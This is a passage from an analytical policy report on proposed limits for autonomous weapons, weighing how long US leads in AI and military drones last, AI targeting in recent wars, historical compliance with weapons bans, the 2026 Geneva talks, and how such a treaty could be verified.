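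Simmons-Edler and colleagues would close that gap by including systems that use machine learning to advise on lethal force. But they think a fixed treaty would be too rigid, so they would rely on a voluntary forum that sets technical standards and updates them as the technology changes. Governments could leave the forum whenever they liked.

The limits on landmines are a discouraging precedent for restrictions on autonomous weapons. In 1980 governments agreed on limits for mines, which the ICRC describes as rudimentary autonomous weapons. These soon proved too weak, so in 1996 governments added requirements to fence and monitor minefields and to limit how long some mines stayed active. A year later most countries decided that even the stronger limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. The second tier of the proposed treaty relies on the same kinds of limits on time,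 place and supervision.

Such limits might not save the battalion in Earl Attlee's other example, which had given up fighting. A drone that attacked only vehicles would satisfy the ICRC's rule on targets, but it could still hit the battalion's parked vehicles and kill the men beside them. The commander's existing legal duty to foresee this would still apply.

Supporters can reply that the restrictions are meant to limit future uses. The ICRC warns that armies are beginning to use autonomous weapons in more places and against more kinds of target, and a rule that matches today's practice would stop them from going further. That would be worth having, but it would also require armies to give up useful capabilities, so Browne's assurance about military potential would become less true as the technology improved. The ban on targeting people would have this effect first. Drone operators in Ukraine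 attack soldiers on foot every day, and an army losing its radio links to jamming will want drones that can make these attacks without a radio link.

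## Whether a lead in military AI lasts and decides wars

How much an army loses by giving up jam-proof drones depends on how long it would have stayed ahead and whether being ahead would have won it any battles. People who make the advantage argument tend to treat these as one question, but a lead can last for years without winning anything, and even a few weeks' lead can decide a battle if it comes at the right moment.

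### The gap between American and Chinese models

The best data on how long leads last cover general-purpose AI models rather than weapons. The shrinking American lead that Abiri cited, down to 1.7 percent in February 2025, comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives 0.4 percent for that month and 2.7 percent for March 2026, so by its figures the lead grew slightly over the following year.

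All these percentages come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores that resemble chess ratings. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead implies that voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400))). Only the difference in points is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage gap from 2.7 to 1.6 percent without any change in voters' preferences.

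The lag in months is easier to interpret. It is the time since the United States first had a model as good as China's best is now. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. The centre chose its tests in advance and included unpublished ones. DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent to 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a well-known set of science questions, but 44 to 78 on an unpublished programming test.

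In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at some coding tasks (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought China's lag had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

K3 did much worse at hacking, which has more obvious military uses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The strongest American models ran code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 cases, while K3 did so in none. But the lag has been shrinking even in hacking. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models released before K3 were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared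 with six to ten months for leading open models through most of 2025.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes a Tsinghua University dean who estimated an even shorter lag of two to three months. It also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15 percent to 3 percent during 2026, which cannot be on the same scale as Stanford's 2.7 percent in March.

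Estimates of the lead for 2026 thus range from two months to about eight. Abiri is right that no single advance stays exclusive for long. But American companies kept a short lead on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025 by producing each new advance before Chinese companies had matched the last one.

### How AI spreads and what slows it

Chinese companies stay close to American ones with far less computing power. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

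Armies that are behind in AI can get some of the knowledge they need for free. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computers can then run and adapt the model, including an army that has never trained a large one. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best of these open models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones.

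Ideas also spread between companies without the model weights. Several companies had their own reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI releasing the first one. Abiri adds that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and that a breach at OpenAI in 2023 exposed details of its development work.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, is the route that worries American officials most. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the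 main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and Lambert thought distillation had contributed little to K3. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

Chinese companies also smuggle American chips or rent them in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for large-scale renting. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has already delayed a model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Adding six months to a lag of two to eight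 months would make it eight to fourteen months, still less than the eighteen to twenty-four that Chris McGuire thought export controls could achieve.

Weapons are harder to copy than models. In a 2019 article in *International Security*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that modern weapons have become so complex that even a state with stolen plans struggles to reproduce them, because much of the skill is in the heads of engineers and workers. The argument is good for stealth aircraft but weaker for small drones, which are much simpler. Their targeting software can run on a cheap computer that either side can buy, so a lead in giant language models helps them very little. Battlefield data may give a longer lead. Ukraine's collection of combat images took years of war to build, and no company can produce an equivalent by distillation.

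### AI guidance in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by video from its camera. The radio link often fails just before impact, because the drone drops behind trees or hills and because jammers tend to be near likely targets. AI guidance is meant to cover those last few hundred metres. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. A computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new camera frame and steers towards it, with or without a signal. The guidance doesn't help if jamming starts before the pilot has found a target, and it can lose a vehicle that drives into smoke or under trees.

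The most quoted hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She wrote in March 2025 that guidance of this kind raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army needs about seven drones for each hit at a 15 percent success rate, but fewer than two at 75 percent.

The improvement may be smaller than that. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. If the other 20 to 40 percent reached them, guidance would multiply the hits by about two to four rather than five. Nobody has published a trial in which the same crews flew guided and unguided drones against the same jamming, and much of the information comes from people who make or sell the equipment.

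Even a fivefold improvement might not have noticeably moved the front line at first, because few drones used AI. According to Bondar, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million in all.

Both armies also found a way around jamming that needs no AI. In 2024, Russian crews began using drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukrainian manufacturers were producing their own in quantity within about a year. Countermeasures can come even faster. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

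The fibre-optic drones are the best example of a new drone helping to move the front. In early 2025 Russia sent Rubicon, its specialist drone centre, to the Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops held Russian territory and depended on one main road. Drones made the road deadly, and in March the Ukrainians retreated. Russia also had more soldiers there, including North Koreans, so the drones were only part of the reason. Elsewhere the front moved slowly. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington estimates that Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025.

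Drones still matter. Small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, according to Watling and Reynolds. An army without them would probably have lost a great deal of ground. A weapon that both sides have doesn't win the war for either, but a side without it might lose. The Ministry of Defence fears being that side. The war is not a direct test of that fear, because both armies have had drones.

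A pilot chooses the target in nearly all the cases behind the published drone hit rates. The ICRC's proposed rules do not cover drones used that way, so they would leave the best-documented military benefit of AI untouched. A treaty would restrict drones that search for targets by themselves, such as the Russian V2U, and there is far less evidence about those.

### Targeting software in other wars

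Israel and the United States have used AI mainly to find targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said one system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza in 2021, compared with the 50 a year that analysts had once produced. Israel used such software throughout the Gaza war that began in October 2023 against Hamas, which had nothing comparable. Hamas still had fighters and controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began two years later.

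The Associated Press reported that Israeli intelligence officers used AI to sort through data before Israel's surprise attack on Iran in June 2025. Israel killed many senior commanders on the first day and soon controlled much of Iran's airspace. It also had modern American aircraft, agents inside Iran and drones smuggled into the country, so it is impossible to tell how much the AI added. The fighting stopped after twelve days with Iran's government still in power.

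The United States used AI on a larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that AI tools helped his staff sift large amounts of data in seconds while humans decided what to strike. His forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day. Iran still used missiles, drones and the threat of further attacks to keep most merchant ships out of the Strait of Hormuz for weeks.

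In all three cases the side with the better software was also much stronger in the air. The software probably let that side strike more often, but it did not make the enemy give up. In Gaza, a large technical lead was not enough to destroy a much weaker opponent in two years.

### Two earlier leads

HMS Dreadnought joined the Royal Navy in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns where most battleships had four, and steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first equivalent, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909. Britain's lead therefore lasted less than three years, and Britain fought no naval war during that time.

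The lead was expensive for Germany, which had to widen the Kiel Canal so that the new ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. It was also expensive for Britain, because Dreadnought made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete. Admirals could argue that Britain would have gained little by waiting, since the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships.

Britain stayed ahead by building more modern battleships and battlecruisers than Germany, and in August 1914 it had 29 to Germany's 17. At Jutland in 1916, Britain lost more ships and men than Germany but kept control of the North Sea, and its blockade of Germany continued. Britain's naval superiority helped to win the war, but the war took four years, and that superiority came more from shipbuilding capacity than from a head start in design.

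The American monopoly on atomic weapons was longer and far more one-sided, lasting about four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949. The bombs helped to end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much they mattered compared with the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria. After the war, the monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little leverage. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and its leaders were reluctant to use them. It is plausible, but hard to prove, that the monopoly kept Stalin from going further.

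American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. Soviet physicists tested one almost four years before that, using a design that spies had copied from the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

The American nuclear monopoly is a problem for McGuire's view that a wide lead can get a rival to negotiate. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and hurried to build its own bomb.

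### Adoption

Michael Horowitz has long argued that the advantage goes to the armed forces that adopt a technology best. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that adoption depends on how much the technology costs and how far an organisation must change to use it. Britain had the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had learned to use carriers as their main striking force, while the Royal Navy still used its own largely to support battleships. One reason was that the Royal Air Force had controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the interwar period.

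Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. He argued that if companies develop AI for civilian markets, it will spread quickly and being first will bring only a brief advantage. The advantage would last longer for uses with no civilian equivalent.

A country that trails in developing AI can still lead in its military use if its armed forces adopt it faster. Suppose that Chinese companies are seven months behind American ones, that the PLA takes three years to put a new model into wide use, and that the US military takes five, Paul Scharre's estimate of how far it lagged behind the companies. The PLA would then have the capability 43 months after American companies developed it, 17 months before the US military. The three-year figure is hypothetical, and Chinese experts' complaints about poor data and unreliable systems suggest that the PLA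 may be no faster. But analysts can infer little about a military lead from a lead in models unless they also measure how long each military takes to adopt them.

### When a few months might be enough

Supporters of speed can reply that a lead only has to outlast the war. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he planned to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed craft if China invaded, to gain about a month for other forces to arrive. A war game that CSIS ran 24 times for a 2023 report typically covered three or four weeks of fighting. Neither side could copy and mass-produce a new weapon in that time, though either might find a way to jam one.

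This is a good argument that short leads can matter, but a country benefits only if it has the lead when the fighting starts. China would choose the date of an invasion, and it would be unlikely to invade when it knew it was behind. An American lead could therefore help by making Chinese leaders wait, but they would have to know about it, and they could then start working on a countermeasure.

The argument also has less bearing on a treaty than it seems to. Many targets in the strait would be warships, which the ICRC's rules would let autonomous weapons attack unless the clause on machine learning banned those weapons. The restriction to targets that are military by nature would matter most for civilian ferries, which the PLA has practised using to carry troops and vehicles. A human would have to choose each ferry to be attacked.

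AI that speeds up its own development could make a short lead much more valuable. Epoch AI suggested in April 2026 that companies with the best models and the most computers could use them to accelerate research and pull ahead, even if rivals' share of computing power stayed the same. If some measure of ability doubles every seven months, a leader seven months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If the doubling time fell to one month for both of them, the same seven-month lead would make the leader 2^7, or 128, times as capable.

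James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even an enormous advantage from AI would not make it safe to invade a rival with nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to find and destroy every weapon at once, without having tested the plan in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect their controls from outside networks. Fearon's argument is strongest for an attack on the rival's homeland. It is less reassuring for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and might face a Chinese army with better AI.

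### Evidence that would settle the matter

Ukraine could answer much of this from its own records. Its drone units film their strikes, and the government rewards them for hits that the video confirms. If brigades received AI guidance at different times, analysts could compare the change in each brigade's hits per drone with the change in similar brigades that didn't have it yet. They could also check whether the brigades with AI guidance held more ground, and how many weeks passed before Russian jamming or camouflage reduced the benefit.

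For a treaty, the important comparison is between drones that follow a target a pilot has chosen and drones that find their own, especially when the targets are soldiers. If drones that find their own targets let a brigade hold ground that other brigades lost, and kept doing so for months, Britain would have the evidence it now lacks for its claim that a ban could lead to lost battles. That claim would be much weaker if pilots using fibre-optic drones or simple target-lock software did about as well.

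A war between great powers is harder to study before it happens. The closest substitute is an exercise in which the opposing force is free to jam, deceive and copy, and the army uses only equipment that its ordinary units already have. To measure how long a lead lasts, the organisers would have to repeat the exercise every few months and let the opposing force use what it had learned.

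## Whether rivals would accept rules and keep them

A ban on autonomous weapons would put Britain at less of a disadvantage if its enemies obeyed it too, however useful the weapons prove in battle. An enemy could refuse to join a treaty, or join and cheat. The talks in Geneva show which states are willing to join, and the history of other banned weapons gives some idea of when members cheat.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

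States began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on them "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as Stop Killer Robots noted. The next month the CCW's members gave a group of government experts the more modest job of agreeing on elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

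By September 2025 the experts had a draft, and 42 states declared that its elements were ready for negotiation. Britain did not join them. Moving to negotiation matters because experts in Geneva who may only discuss a text can revise it for years without any government having to decide whether to adopt it.

A year later, on the last scheduled day of the experts' talks, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement. The 128 members approved a text the next day, but campaigners accused the two countries and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

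The CCW's members review it about every five years, and their seventh review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, the CCW's term for an added agreement on one type of weapon. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Americans preferred voluntary norms, and the Russians repeated that existing law is enough, as Jurist reported. Britain, France and Germany supported talks on an instrument but did not want to fix its legal form in advance, although Germany had earlier backed a binding one.

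Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates spent Friday night arguing over a few words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes that night in a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The account is partisan, but its description of the outcome matches news agency reports. By two in the morning, supporters had stopped insisting on a binding result and asked only to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

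Experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument and then recommend either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any member can still refuse at the end. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Thöni had some reason to be pleased, since the new mandate covers the instrument itself rather than only its elements, but that is a small step for three years of work.

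The talks support half of the Ministry of Defence's prediction. Russia will not accept binding rules now, and neither will the United States, Britain's main ally. But Russia's conduct fits badly with the Earl of Minto's claim that a treaty would be a "gift to our adversaries". If Russian diplomats had seen a treaty as a way to restrict Britain while Russia cheated, they would probably have welcomed it. Instead they resisted a text that did not yet bind anyone. They more likely expect rules to limit Russia's weapons or damage its reputation.

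Their refusal does not show what Russia would do if it joined. Refusals are also not always permanent. The United States took about fourteen years to join the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

### A treaty without the great powers

Supporters of regulation do better in the UN General Assembly, where no state can veto a resolution. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign earlier reported committee votes of 161 to 3 in November 2024 (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 to 5 a year later (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The United States voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025.

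These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, and a government can vote for that without accepting any rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. At least 33 of the states that voted yes in October are therefore not on the campaign's list.

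Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to start a new process outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine treaty did in the 1990s. The choice of forum matters to the advantage argument because Article 7 of the CCW requires members to follow a protocol toward each other, but toward an outside state only if that state also accepts and applies it. If Britain joined a CCW protocol and Russia did not, the protocol's limits on use would not normally apply in a war between them. Britain would still have to obey the rest of humanitarian law. If the protocol also banned developing a weapon, as the ICRC proposes for some types, Britain might not have that weapon to use.

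The landmine treaty makes no such exception, since its members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances". If Russia and the United States keep blocking talks in Geneva, supporters may well write a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way. That treaty would be the one-sided rule the Ministry of Defence fears, though Britain could decline to join.

### China's narrow ban

China's position has been less clear than Russia's. It abstained on the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. In Geneva in 2018, its diplomats said they wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development.

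China's 2022 working paper divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, works without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and teaches itself new abilities beyond what people expected. Even the V2U, the Russian drone that reportedly finds its own targets, would probably not count as unacceptable, because nobody has suggested that it keeps learning by itself.

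China could sign a treaty with that wording and fully comply without giving up anything the PLA wants, and Britain would not have to give up anything either. Military powers are more willing to sign a narrow ban, but such a ban changes less of what they do.

### Promises that cost little

Governments have also tried non-binding promises. Those that endorsed the American-led declaration of 2023 promised, among other things, to test their military AI and to be able to switch off systems that act in unintended ways. Russia and China did not endorse it.

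A separate series of summits began in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use of military AI. In Seoul in September 2024, China did not endorse a more specific document. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, including Britain but not the United States or China. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. Yet none of these texts was legally binding, so fear of a military disadvantage cannot fully explain why support fell.

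Washington and Beijing made their clearest joint promise on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or set up a way to check compliance, and Russia was not involved.

Each country has reason to keep its promise of human control over nuclear weapons even if the other breaks it, because a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner as well as the enemy. The promise is therefore believable, but it is a poor model for limits on drones, where a government might gain by breaking its word. It also did not lead the United States to support UN action on the subject. In November 2025, the United States and Russia both opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which a General Assembly committee approved by 115 votes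 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### How earlier rules fared

Supporters of a treaty often cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Before the ban, the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese state company was selling another, the ZM-87. The ban prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined. No army has since blinded enemy soldiers with lasers on any large scale, although the ban provides for no inspections. But armies gave up little, because they kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people, and their soldiers can usually shoot enemies they might otherwise have blinded.

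The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, required the United States and Russia to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons while international inspectors watched. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

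Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention hid weapons or made new ones. Syria joined in 2013 and used the nerve agent sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, killing more than 80 people. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Several Western governments also accuse Russian troops of using chemicals to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches. These are serious breaches, but no member is known to have rebuilt an arsenal as large as those of the Cold War.

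The Soviet breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to what the Ministry of Defence fears. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. Britain had given up its own even earlier and wrote the first draft of the treaty. The Soviet government joined the treaty and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect it.

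In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

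A rival had thus signed a treaty and cheated on a huge scale for more than fifteen years. Yet it is hard to name anything that Britain or the United States lost by obeying the treaty. A war might have changed that, but the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. It also had little wish to keep biological weapons, which Richard Nixon's advisers considered unreliable and feared poorer countries might copy. A country can live with a one-sided ban on a weapon it does not want, but armies want drones that can operate despite jamming, so a one-sided ban on those may be harder to accept.

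Countries can follow a weapons ban for years and then leave it. Members of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines destroyed more than 55 million mines and rarely broke its rules, although Russia, China and the United States never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where Russian troops laid mines along much of the front, several of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012.

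These withdrawals support the ministry's view that a country with a dangerous neighbour will not tolerate a limit that the neighbour ignores. They also show that a treaty need not end a country's "freedom of action", since all five countries left lawfully with six months' notice. But under the landmine treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing member is at war. Ukraine, a member since 2006, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing, although the text has no provision for suspension.

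The CCW has a similar rule and requires a year's notice to withdraw. If the country in Earl Attlee's example of jammed drones had joined a protocol that applied to its war, it could have withdrawn in time only by giving notice at least a year before the fighting began.

A 1936 protocol on submarine warfare is a closer match for the restrictions in a two-tier treaty, because it limited how navies used a weapon they intended to keep. Naval powers promised that a submarine would not sink a merchant ship until the crew and passengers were safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. A submarine usually had to surface to obey, which deprived it of its main protection. Germany joined in 1936 and abandoned the rule soon after war began in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg, the judges found that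 Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol but did not base his sentence on those violations, because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way. Even states that generally respect the law are evidently tempted to break a rule that puts their forces at a disadvantage in wartime.

### Value, clarity and checking

| Rules | Military value of what they forbid | Clarity of the line | Means of checking | Record |
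|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, 1936 | Very high in a long war | Clear | Survivors' reports | Both sides abandoned them |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for the West, higher for Moscow | Blurred, because defensive research is legal | None | Vast Soviet breach |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Moderate | Fairly clear | Inspectors | Declared stockpiles gone, some cheating |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Fairly clear | None | Kept |
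| Landmines, 1997 | High for Russia's neighbours | Clear | Mainly members' own reports | Rarely broken, but five members left |

Each weapon's military value best explains this record. Navies dropped the rule on submarines because obeying it was too dangerous, even though the rule was clear and survivors could report breaches. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted without inspectors because few armies wanted the weapons. Inspections seem to matter most for weapons whose value falls between these extremes. Chemical weapons were useful enough to tempt some governments, and inspections made it difficult to keep a large stockpile secret.

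Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared many more cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that restraint depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its horrors, whether the rule is clear, and whether states can verify compliance. Simple bans have tended to succeed more often than complicated ones because soldiers can understand them and breaches are obvious.

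Low military value can be a circular explanation for why governments gave up a weapon, because historians may have concluded that it was useless from the fact that governments gave it up. Landmines provide a useful check, because Finland joined the ban on them in 2012 and left in 2026. The mines had not improved in that time, but Finland's fear of Russia had grown. A weapon's value depends on who might attack, so a ban that looks easy to keep in peacetime may become harder to keep.

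Some rules in the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons are more likely to last than others. Armies have little use for unpredictable weapons, so a ban on them might last, as the ban on blinding lasers has, if drafters did not define them to include everything that uses machine learning. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is simple to state but would be harder to keep, given how much armies in Ukraine rely on drones against infantry. Limits on a drone's operating time and area could be abandoned in war, as the submarine rule was, because they would hamper an army most when it was losing.

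An early ban might avoid some of this difficulty. NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists believe armed forces have in a few cases used drones that can strike targets independently, but have not yet deployed them widely. If the new talks in Geneva take until the end of 2028, such drones may be in wide use by then.

### Why software is hard to inspect

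Inspectors can count missiles or measure a ship's guns, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's hardware whether it violates a ban on drones that choose people as targets. A banned drone could contain a camera, a small computer and an explosive charge, the same parts as a legal drone that follows a target its pilot has picked. The two may differ only in whether the program waits for the pilot to confirm the target.

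Examining the software would help a little. The part that recognises objects is usually a neural network, which consists of millions of numbers with no labels to explain them, so inspectors would have to show it images and record how it responded. A response to people would not prove that the drone was illegal, because a legal drone might also need to recognise people to avoid them.

Even if the software passed, the owner could install a different version after the inspectors left. Inspectors could guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the software and changes if anyone alters it. They could later pick drones at random and check that the codes still matched. This might work in a peacetime depot, but an army is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to its drone units during a war, when it is most tempted to change the software.

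Inspections also expose secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring close enough to reveal cheating may also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, so states often prefer to keep arming. The problem is acute for targeting software, because an inspector who can test which vehicles a drone spares can also learn how to disguise a tank as one of them.

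Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking attacks instead of programs in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Under such a system, an army would keep a record of each attack, including the order a human gave and what the operator could see. It would immediately send an international body only the record's digital fingerprint. If somebody later accused the army of an illegal attack, it would hand over the record, and investigators could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the record.

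Such a system suits drones that lock on to a target a pilot has chosen, because the system can record the pilot's choice before jamming cuts the link. It would do less to expose a deliberate cheat, who could leave illegal attacks out of the records or tell operators to approve targets they had not looked at. Investigators would need wreckage or a witness to detect an unrecorded attack.

Scharre and Lamberth also considered limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a machine's physical characteristics and behaviour. A treaty could limit the range or explosive charge of any drone capable of autonomous attack, and inspectors could measure both. That would reduce the harm from cheating but would also restrict many legal drones. A ban on powerful onboard computers would not separate legal drones from illegal ones either, because legal drones also need computing power to follow a chosen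 target.

Monitoring the large computing centres that train advanced AI models might help with a treaty on those models, but it would reveal little about drones, because programs that can find people in video are small and anyone can download them.

The best evidence may come from the battlefield. Soldiers capture drones that fail to explode, and engineers can examine their computers, as Ukrainian specialists did with the V2U. Engineers could also reasonably suspect that drones were choosing their own targets if drones with no optical fibre kept finding new ones deep inside a heavily jammed area. But this evidence arrives only after a war has started, and a government accused by its enemy will deny the accusation.

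### The odds of getting caught

A treaty can deter cheating even when detection is uncertain. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gets 3 if both sides hold back and 4 if it alone races. Suppose both sign a treaty under which a state caught cheating loses 2 points. If *q* is the probability of getting caught, cheating is worth 4 − 2*q* on average. Restraint is worth 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when *q* is 0.5 or more. Cheating is worth 3.2 with a 40 percent chance of detection and 2.8 with a 60 percent chance.

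To deter cheating, the chance of detection, *q*, must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. If cheating gains 1 point, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough with a penalty of 4 points, but detection must be certain with a penalty of 1. If a weapon were so valuable that cheating brought 3 extra points, a penalty of 2 could not deter it even if detection were certain, which is consistent with what happened to the submarine rule.

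The calculation assumes a penalty, but somebody has to impose it. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and members of the chemical weapons treaty later suspended some of Syria's rights. After the Salisbury poisoning, Western governments expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats. Russia could withstand the expulsions, and a state already under heavy sanctions has less left to lose. The other side could also retaliate by racing, but that would reduce the violator's payoff by only one point a round, so a penalty of 2 would take two rounds.

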